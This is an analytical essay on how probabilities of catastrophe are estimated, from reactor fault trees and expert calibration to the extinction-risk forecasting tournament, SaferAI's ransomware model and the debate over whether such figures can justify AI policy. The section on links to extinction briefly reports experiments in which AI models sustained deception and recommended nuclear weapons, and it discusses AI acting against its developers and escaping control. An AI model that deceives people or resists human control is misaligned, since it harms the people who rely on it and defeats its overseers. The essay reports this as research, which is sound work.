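The calculations are more accurate lower in the fault tree, where failures are common enough to count. Siu and colleagues cite a comparison of five types of safety system, in which calculated reliability roughly matched operating records for four and the fifth had too little data. They also note that early analysts relied on expert judgment for how often things go wrong at a plant in the first place. Later counts showed that these estimates were too high, so the experts, unlike NASA's managers, had erred toward caution.

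### Testing experts on known answers

An organizer can test experts without waiting for an accident. Roger Cooke, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about combining evidence on climate sensitivity, developed the best-known method. Experts answer the questions the organizer cares about, such as the pressure at which a containment would burst, along with questions from the same field whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value.

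A well-calibrated expert who gives 90 percent ranges for 20 test questions should miss about two. An expert who misses eight is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated one would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests. Experts can avoid misses by giving wide ranges, so Cooke's method also rewards narrow ones. It then gives better performers more weight in the combined answer, whereas a simple average weights everyone equally.

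Specialists often do poorly on such tests, usually because their ranges are too narrow. Critics of the weighting point out that an organizer who sets the weights and checks the result on the same questions will make the method look better than it is. It is fairer to set the weights using some of the questions and score the combined answer on the others. A harder problem is that skill on the test questions may not carry over to the real one. An engineer who knows very well how often pumps fail may have little idea what molten fuel will do to concrete.

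These tests compare experts with one another, so they cannot show whether judgment does better or worse than counting. They do show that judgment estimates vary in quality and that an organizer can measure some of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar point about politics, where they say trained forecasters have outperformed subject specialists, but they deny that anyone can measure such differences for very rare events.

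### Catching an overestimate

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1 percent. Assuming the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better than G under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. They conclude that such overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

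The numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck in which events each drew. Narayanan and Kapoor drop constant factors, and restoring them raises the logarithmic figure to about two billion. But an evaluator can give both forecasters the same questions. Their answers are then identical whenever the true probability is above 1 percent, so the luck on those questions cancels out.

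Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event probability p scores ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 percent, F says 0.2 percent and G says 1 percent. F scores about 0.008 higher than G if the event does not happen, and ln 5, or about 1.6, lower if it does. Since the event has a 99.8 percent chance of not happening, F scores about 0.005 higher per question on average.

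Let e be G's floor. When a rare event doesn't happen, F gains about e − p, which adds up to e²/2 over every p from 0 to e. When the event does happen, which has probability p, F loses ln(e/p), and p × ln(e/p) adds up to e²/4 over the same range. Averaged over all questions, F's lead is therefore about e²/2 − e²/4, or e²/4 per question.

The variance comes almost entirely from the rare events that happen. It is the sum of p × ln(e/p)², which is also e²/4. After N questions, F's expected lead is Ne²/4, and the lead's standard deviation is the square root of that. F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so Ne²/4 must be 1.645², or about 2.7, which makes N 10.8/e². For a floor of 1 percent, N is 108,000, about a thousandth of the number in the essay. With the Brier score, N is about 81,000 rather than a trillion.

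Both figures assume that F's lead follows a bell curve, which is slightly wrong because the result depends on a few surprises. Correcting for this raises the logarithmic figure to about 140,000 questions. Only about 1,400 of those have a true probability below 1 percent, and the rest contribute nothing to the comparison, so an evaluator who asked only about rare events would need only about 1,400 questions. G would forecast 1 percent for each, which implies 14 events, but only about seven would happen. If G's forecasts were right, the chance of seven or fewer would be 3 percent.

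Cruder errors are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about forecasters who overestimate rare risks by orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1 percent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5 percent. Nuclear analysts found an overestimate in much this way, by comparing the experts' early figures with plant records.

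Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic rule pushes forecasts up, because a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. They suggest that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of their range, but add in a footnote that the best answer is more precisely the average. Someone who thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be right should say about 1 in 2,000. This is near the top of the range, but it is also the correct probability given that person's beliefs.

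None of this makes forecasts of human extinction testable. The 300 or 1,400 questions would have to be independent of one another and similar enough to extinction for skill to carry over, and nobody has such a set. Questions about bankruptcies or floods could show that a forecaster generally overestimates rare events, but the same forecaster might overestimate floods and not extinction, or the reverse. The number of rare-event questions needed also grows as the floor falls, to about 14,000 for a floor of 1 in 1,000 and 14 million for a floor of 1 in a million.

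Some tournaments reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this worked for forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies, but people who share a mistake can predict one another very well.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives would not help much either. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among specialists and 0.38 percent among forecasters. If someone considered the two estimates equally likely to be right and humanity reached 2100, the odds would move only from 50–50 to about 51–49 in favor of the forecasters, because survival had a probability of 97 percent under the specialists' estimate and 99.62 percent under the forecasters'.

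## How are probabilities of AI catastrophe built, and which of the three do they use?

The 2022 tournament that produced the medians of 3 percent and 0.38 percent also included questions about nearer-term events, and the dates for some of those forecasts have now passed. It is the best-documented case of people estimating the risk from AI by judgment alone.

### Judgment alone

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in a four-stage tournament over four months. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts, for explanations that improved other people's forecasts and, on distant events, for predicting one another's answers.

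*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion. The AI specialists also disagreed among themselves. The middle half of their estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, a factor of 48, while the two groups' medians differed by only a factor of eight.

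The participants also had to write down their reasons. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes these as speculation without quantitative models, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run better, and accidentally kill everyone. Another was that it would look for resources in space and leave people alone.

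Such estimates still draw loosely on the past and on theory. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) discusses a related study that compared a "concerned" group, who gave an existential catastrophe from AI a 25 percent chance, with skeptics who gave it 0.1 percent. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and the skeptics pointed out that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Both groups were appealing to a reference class, though neither counted cases. The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which is a rough way of using a model. A reader can't tell how much of the 25 percent came from past cases and how much from theory.

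### What the scoring found

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. Both groups had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

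The specialists' greater accuracy on these four questions does not show that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. All four questions depended on the same rapid progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

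The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between how accurate people were on these questions and how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. Two simple formulas based on past data, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, were at least as accurate as the judgment of individual forecasters. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Neither formula helps estimate the probability of extinction, because humanity has survived every year so far.

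More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the specialists 9 percent.

### A model of ransomware

For smaller harms, researchers have started to build estimates more like those of the nuclear engineers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack for the research organization SaferAI. In the scenario they worked out in most detail, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom.

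Murray and colleagues first estimated the annual damage without AI. They multiplied 10 such groups by 200 attacks per group per year, a 6.4 percent chance that an attack succeeds, and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, which gives $102 million a year.

The estimate of ten groups combines data and guesses. One ransomware gang, LockBit, had 193 affiliates (criminals who rent its software) at its peak. From this, Murray and colleagues guessed that the main gangs have 700 affiliates in total, that 200 of these are groups of the right size, and that 40 percent of those groups attack companies of this kind. They then applied two published percentages, one for groups that both steal and encrypt data (40 percent) and one for attacks that begin with a software flaw (29 percent). The result was nine groups, which they rounded up to ten.

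They estimated the number of attacks a year in three ways. The working hours available to a group implied 150, figures on past victims and convictions implied 350, and the income a group would need to keep its members motivated implied 400. They settled on 200. But the figure of 350 assumes that 10 percent of attacks succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4 percent, the same figures on victims would imply about 550 attacks, which is above the range they allowed.

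The 6.4 percent is the product of the probabilities of nine steps. The attackers have a 60 percent chance of getting in, a 50 percent chance of running their programs without being stopped, a 70 percent chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on. Murray and colleagues looked for statistics on each step but found few that fitted. For the second step, for example, they knew that about half of companies had software that can detect such programs. They weighed this against the attackers' ability to hide and chose 50 percent, with a range from 20 to 90.

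Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Input | Most likely value | 90 percent range | Annual damage over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | $10 million to $410 million |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | $38 million to $256 million |
| Cost of recovery per attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | $60 million to $213 million |
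| Chance of running programs | 50% | 20% to 90% | $41 million to $184 million |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% | $43 million to $154 million |

The number of groups has the largest effect of any single input. The nine steps also have a large effect when they all vary together. In a formal test, Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

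### Adding AI to the model

Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI would change each number, using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In late 2025, the best AI systems solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench.

No data connect these scores to crime, so nine cybersecurity experts estimated the connection. They judged, for instance, how likely the group would be to get in if it had an AI that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty. Each expert had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, which made 50 estimates, each with a range. They then discussed their answers and revised them. According to SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario.

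For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. They also did this for the ransomware scenario to compare the simulated experts with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70 percent lower.

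Finally, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each input from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated the process many times. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a 90 percent range of $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Multiplying their most likely values, as in the calculation without AI, gives about $260 million. For an AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks, the same multiplication gives about $590 million.

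The human experts expected much larger increases in damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten, so the choice of whom to ask can matter as much as any input in the table. SaferAI also found that the estimated damage depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench. Some of the links between benchmarks and inputs are very loose. For example, the model ties ransom size to Cybench scores because some of its puzzles involve encryption, though Murray and colleagues say the two are probably not closely related.

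In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' tendency to give narrow, symmetrical ranges. Such ranges can lower the damage estimate regardless of AI's effect, because they can leave out rare, very costly attacks. If an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 1 percent chance of costing $1 billion, the average is about $11 million. An estimator who overlooks the rare case would estimate the average at $1 million.

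This is a blended estimate, like those for reactors and hurricanes, but it relies less on counting and more on judgment. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet tested the models against records of real attacks. Such a test is possible, though, and Murray and colleagues made a rough start. They calculate that without AI, the groups collect about $20 million in ransoms. If every affiliate earned as much per person, the total would be around $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that victims are recorded as paying in 2024.

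### Should experts estimate the steps or the total?

In a comment on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader argued that it would be better to describe the AI to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do. The model assumes that its inputs are independent and that defenses stay the same, but a profitable attack would attract more criminals, and heavy losses would make companies spend more on security. Experts can account for these effects when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate the chance of a single step. The reader added that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they disagree about the model, and the organizer has hidden this by choosing the model for them.

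SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total may be picturing different attacks. The steps also show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to decide what to protect. SaferAI conceded that it did not know whether combining the steps loses as much accuracy as separating them gains, and it hopes to try both methods. Pielke's experiment with the hurricane forecast gives the reader's objection some support, because the organizer's list of models seems to have mattered more in that experiment than the experts' weights.

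### Larger attacks and fewer cases

Criminals have launched thousands of ransomware attacks, but very destructive computer worms, which spread by themselves, are much rarer. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines case studies of past worms, a model of attackers' abilities and motives, and a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. When respondents assumed that AI had made it widely possible to develop the powerful software exploits such worms need, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

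The damage estimate is conditional on AI providing this ability, and the probability of that is left to tests of the AI systems themselves. This division is sensible because a developer can run such tests before releasing a system, but nobody can run a trial of a worldwide worm.

For the US power grid, the record stops at less severe events. A report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic cyberattack as one that blacks out around 100 million people for about a week. That would be some 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. An analyst could extrapolate that far, but would have nothing like the Moon's craters to check the result against.

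### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

SaferAI studied a few scenarios in depth. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead try to cover as many dangers as possible, and accept rougher estimates for each. Assessors start with a long list of an AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as advanced as it could plausibly get and everything else stayed the same. They then trace the steps from the AI system to the harm, and also work backward from the harm to its possible causes, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees.

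Wisakanto and colleagues think the engineers' methods have to be adapted for AI. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. An AI system may also fail in ways that no diagram included. They therefore ask assessors for a band, such as an order of magnitude, rather than an exact probability.

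Probability ranges avoid false precision, but they widen quickly when an analyst combines them. If a harm requires four steps and each has a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the probability of all four is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000.

Assessors have to document the method and evidence behind each important step. They may use measurements or a tested model, structured expert judgment, or a description without numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues expect judgment to be most common for steps that take place in society, such as harm spreading from one institution to others. A reader of the full assessment could see which steps came from judgment, but the assessors then reconcile theory, test results and opinion into a single published risk level for each danger.

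### Thresholds without probabilities

AI companies have mostly managed risk without estimating it. In 2025, Murray and colleagues wrote that companies usually test whether a system has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does. SaferAI cites an OpenAI threshold that a system crosses if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A test can show whether a system helps a novice, but the threshold doesn't include the probability that anyone will use that help to make a weapon. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has a benchmark for the outcome itself: core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

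Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) write in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts some emphasis on modeling how harm would come about. A company can do such modeling without giving any numbers, and Murray and colleagues offer their method as a way to add them.

### Three answers about one die

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability is the wrong form of answer when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of it landing on a star depends on the three sides you haven't seen.

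One side in six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides definitely have none, which leaves four that could, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Giving each hidden side even odds of having a star would make the probability 5/12, or about 42 percent.

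Lohn proposes that experts divide their certainty into three parts that add up to one: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. In his formula, the probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two.

Experts who know very different amounts can arrive at the same probability. An expert who assigns 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and 0 to ignorance gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance. An expert who assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing but also arrives at 25 percent. Splitting the second expert's ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would have given about 50 percent.

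Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could also have reached different probabilities from the same evidence for a catastrophe. If the skeptics put 0.0005 on evidence for a catastrophe, 0.4995 on evidence against it and 0.5 on what nobody knows, their probability would be 0.1 percent. If the concerned group put 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 on the same three parts, theirs would be 25 percent. They would disagree only about the strength of the evidence against a catastrophe and how much nobody knows. Lohn does not think the two groups actually believed this, since their arguments suggest that they also saw the evidence for a catastrophe differently, but nobody asked them in a way that would settle it.

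He proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The extra questions would take little effort and might well show where experts disagree.

Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3 or 4 percent, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. So an analyst given only the 15 and 20 percent could report anything from 3 to 32 percent. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can lead to strange results, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". His main aim is to communicate risk better rather than to measure it more accurately.

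The three parts show how much evidence an expert has but not what kind it is. Lohn allows expert opinion to count as evidence, so accident records and a colleague's hunch could both go into the first part.

### Links without data

The quantitative models of ransomware and worms are blended estimates of limited harms, while the best-known figures for extinction are judgment estimates. SaferAI plans to extend its work to loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, but says its approach there is very different and more qualitative. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that loss of control has no precedent, so the first models of such risks must rely heavily on expert elicitation.

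Some parts of the path to extinction do have data, however. One common version of the path has four links.

| Link | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone builds AI far more capable than people | Trends in test results, and calculations based on the human brain |
| The AI acts against its developers' wishes | Experiments on existing systems |
| People cannot stop it | Analogies and argument |
| Everyone dies as a result | Argument |

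For the first link, several researchers have assumed that an AI as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and have estimated how much that is. This is a model estimate, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. For the second link, Lohn mentions frequencies from two studies. In one, AI models kept up a deception 85 percent of the time, and in the other they recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The reference class for these frequencies is a set of experiments, and nobody knows how often real governments would follow such advice, or how people would respond to a deceptive AI outside the laboratory.

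An analyst could still multiply the probabilities of the four links and call the result a blended estimate. Suppose that trends and experiments justified a probability of 50 percent for each of the first two links. One specialist might then give the last two together a 10 percent chance, and another 0.1 percent. The first specialist would put extinction at 2.5 percent and the second at 0.025 percent. More data on the first two links would not narrow this hundredfold difference. In the ransomware model, estimates of the number of groups differ by a factor of 40, but police records and ransom payments can narrow that range.

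## Is the 2024 split a description of practice or a new ranking?

When specialists' estimates for the last steps to extinction differ by a factor of a hundred, a government has to decide whether to act on any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor say it should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates. Their three-way division could describe how people estimate risks. It could also be a rule about which estimates may justify a restriction, and that rule could be sound even if the description is wrong.

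### What practice looks like

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes practice mainly in one sentence, "Most risk estimates are inductive". Whether that is true depends on what counts as one estimate. It is probably true if every insurance price counts, because a large motor insurer prices millions of policies a year, mostly from accident counts. It is much more doubtful if each kind of hazard counts once, because reactor accidents, severe hurricanes, climate sensitivity and asteroid impacts all get blended estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor explain "inductive" as "based on past observations", which is broad enough to include a reactor study built on pump failures. Under that definition the sentence is true, but it does not show that the three kinds of estimate were ever separate.

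People who take the danger from AI seriously draw a similar contrast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that other risk assessments can use historical data, while estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on theory and expert judgment and have no standard method. *Dark Speculation* (2025) instead says that analysts in established fields can usually list the possible harms and assign probabilities to them. A drug regulator, for example, may already know that a medicine can damage the liver and mainly need to find out how often it does so at a given dose. With the most advanced AI, nobody can be sure that the list of harms is complete. This difference would remain even if drug regulators relied on judgment throughout, so it is a better reason to treat AI as a special case than the claim about induction.

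### The argument from legitimacy

The evidence for the normative reading is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "justification is essential to legitimacy of government", and that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They do not object to academics forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts, and say "we only question its use in the context of public policy". If they objected only because the numbers are bad, they would have to warn companies too.

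Spelled out, the argument has five steps.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject.
2. If it restricts AI development because a catastrophe is likely enough, it has to be able to defend that probability.
3. It can defend a frequency estimate by showing the past cases and a model estimate by showing the theory, but it can defend a bare judgment only by pointing to the forecaster's record.
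4. No record shows that anyone is good at forecasting human extinction.
5. The published probabilities of extinction from AI are bare judgments.

It follows that a government should not restrict AI development on the strength of those probabilities.

The last two steps hold up well for extinction, though evaluators can catch some forecasters who overestimate other rare events. The fifth would be false of the ransomware model. The third is weaker than it looks, because people can check a number and still reject it as a reason. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, give the example of racial profiling in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. They say the controversy is largely about whether police may burden people without reliable signs of personal guilt. An accurate table of crime rates would be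 a frequency estimate, but it would not settle that question.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people can dispute the first step. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they cite California's AI safety bill as evidence that justification matters in practice. They say some scholars opposed the bill because its supporters' reasons did not convince anyone who rejected its unstated premises. But opponents of most laws could say that. One reader of the 2024 essay asked what policymakers should do if much of the national security community put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in the coming year at 5 percent. That estimate would be a judgment about something with hardly any precedent, yet few people would want a government to ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government can prepare for a nuclear attack without restricting its citizens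 very much.

None of the five steps requires engineers or insurers to have kept the three kinds of estimate separate. Even if they never did, the pump engineer can still explain her blended estimate, and a skeptic can redo it with other odds. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be able to give explanations of this kind. The argument therefore still holds, but it now depends on how much of an estimate a skeptic can check. The labels "inductive", "deductive" and "subjective" do not measure this, because it is a matter of degree.

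### What to do when the data run out

Under the engineers' 1995 standard, analysts brought in experts when statistics and models were not enough. Risk scientists still give similar advice. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they often recommend subjective probabilities because frequencies alone cannot express what an assessor does not know. The assessor is supposed to base such a probability on statistics, models and experience.

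Under the older rule, analysts who lack data have a reason to ask an expert for a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor's rule gives them a reason to leave that number out, at least when it would justify a costly restriction. Suppose the one-in-fifty failure rate for the storage tank's alarm came only from an expert. If a regulator used the resulting overflow estimate to close the plant, the owner could object that nobody can show where the one in fifty came from. But if judgment were strictly banned, the regulator would have to wait for alarms to fail before it could estimate the rate.

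Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far. They write that when less is at stake, it matters less whether a forecast would satisfy every reasonable person. They also want forecasters to explain their methods, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification "meets the threshold that they are comfortable with". The harsher the policy, the better the explanation it needs.

Both the list of three sources and the preference for counting predate 2024. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an earlier forum post, contrasted AI forecasts with actuarial tables and argued that any estimate ought to start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. But ten years without a failure did not make the pump's chance of failure zero. Florida's hurricane commission and the Basel Committee had also restricted judgment, but largely because insurers and banks could profit from adjusting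 it. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have added the link between the list and a principle about coercion. On their view, even an honest forecaster with nothing to gain could not give a government sufficient grounds for a restriction.

### Three kinds of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser study how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. They distinguish a probability from the analyst's confidence in it, which is how sound a basis the analyst has for it, and they divide confidence into three parts. The first is the reliability of the evidence, which they measure by how much the estimate still depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. By that measure, ten years of pump records are not very reliable evidence, since one engineer ended at 3.5 percent and another at 1.4 percent. The second is the range of reasonable opinion. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how much the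 analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and money available.

A judgment can be given a high probability but low confidence. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons program. But he could not find the rest of the program, so he gave the judgment low confidence, and Bush decided not to strike. In 2011 analysts disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. President Obama still approved the raid, because the analysts had run out of ways to learn more and bin Laden might leave. A government thus acted on a disputed judgment estimate, though the raid did not restrict what its own citizens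 could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI forecasts do badly on evidence and on range of opinion. They do not discuss the third part, which matters most for timing. In the 2024 essay they say there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. If so, waiting gains little, which would be a reason to decide now. In *AI as Normal Technology* they say that research can give a better idea of whether AI could turn catastrophically against its developers' intentions, which is a reason to wait. The two statements are compatible if several years of experiments can change minds when four months of argument in a tournament could not. In that case, much depends on how many years there are.

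Friedman and Zeckhauser's first part also does not match the three-way split. They describe a doctor who tells a patient she probably does not have a rare disease, only because few people have it. This is a frequency estimate, but they classify it as a judgment without reliable evidence because the doctor has not tested this patient. Their work supports the demand for evidence, but not ranking every frequency estimate above every opinion.

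Close agreement between estimates also doesn't make up for a lack of evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a question from a large survey of AI researchers, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The models' median was 10 percent, the middle 90 percent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, and more reasoning barely changed them. The models' answers therefore look good on range of opinion and on responsiveness. But language models learn from much of the same text, so agreement among 241 of them is hardly better evidence than agreement among a few.

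Governments could ask for the three parts separately instead of rejecting the number. In an experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security officials short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60 or 75 percent chance that the hostages were in the building. They varied the three parts independently, and each influenced how the officials judged the decision. In a second experiment, people without special training could also tell the three apart when making political forecasts. These were paper exercises, but they suggest that the distinctions are clear enough to use.

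### What the numbers add

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer to "cut the charade of quantification". They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would reserve the word "optimist" for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that this is a reason to use numbers. Hickman pointed out that people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" very differently, and that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call a risk "negligible" without saying how small that is.

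In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1 percent chance and would then raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second gives it an 80 percent chance and would move only to 10.2 percent. They therefore disagree about the near future as well as the distant one, and they will find out in the near future who was right about the attack.

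They also reveal a mistake in the example. A 1 percent chance of an attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance that it causes extinction, already gives a one in 100,000 chance of extinction. That is ten times the first person's original estimate, so the three figures cannot all be right. Nobody could have noticed this if the person had only said "very unlikely". Correcting the mistake makes the estimate consistent but doesn't show that the estimate is true.

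Hickman's real case is the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34 percent in mid-December to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. This is good evidence that forecasting can work for wars a few weeks ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, so the case is not evidence against their view of extinction forecasts.

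The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian can have a degree of belief about an event with no precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such probabilities in principle. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that in standard decision theory the reliability of the evidence does not directly affect the choice, and that a range of probabilities can always be reduced to a single probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor are asking what a government can say to citizens who do not share its beliefs, and Bayes' rule does not answer that question.

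### If every estimate contains judgment

A more serious objection is that, in practice, frequency and model estimates also depend on judgment. Someone chose the reference class for car insurance, the damage curve for roofs and the impact size at which an asteroid would ruin harvests. Calling the extinction estimates subjective is therefore not enough to reject them, because the same reasoning would disqualify these other estimates too.

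The best reply is that data restrict some judgments much more than others. Insurance claims from weaker storms limit what one can plausibly guess about roof damage in extreme wind, but no comparable data limit a guess about whether people could stop a superintelligent AI. One can test this reply by varying the input set by judgment and measuring how much the result changes. The figures below come from earlier examples, several of them simplified, so the ratios are only rough.

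| Estimate | Judged input | Result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity, top of the 90 percent range | Choice of prior | 4.7 or 5.7°C | 1.2 |
| Insured hurricane loss for one house | 20 or 25 percent damage | $720 or $920 a year | 1.3 |
| Failure rate of a cooling pump | Weight of the prior | 1 in 40,000 or 1 in 13,000 per hour | 3 |
| Two standby pumps failing together | Which failures count as shared | 1 in 39,000 or 1 in 13,000 demands | 3 |
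| Ransomware damage without AI | 1 or 40 criminal groups | $10 million or $410 million a year | 41 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.1 or 10 percent for the last two links | 0.025 or 2.5 percent | 100 |
| Bank capital for one large fraud | Once in 2,000 or 500 years | Nothing or €500 million | No limit |

The reply holds for the first four rows. But the least stable estimate comes from banking, under regulators' rules, so established practice does not guarantee stability. Ransomware lies in between.

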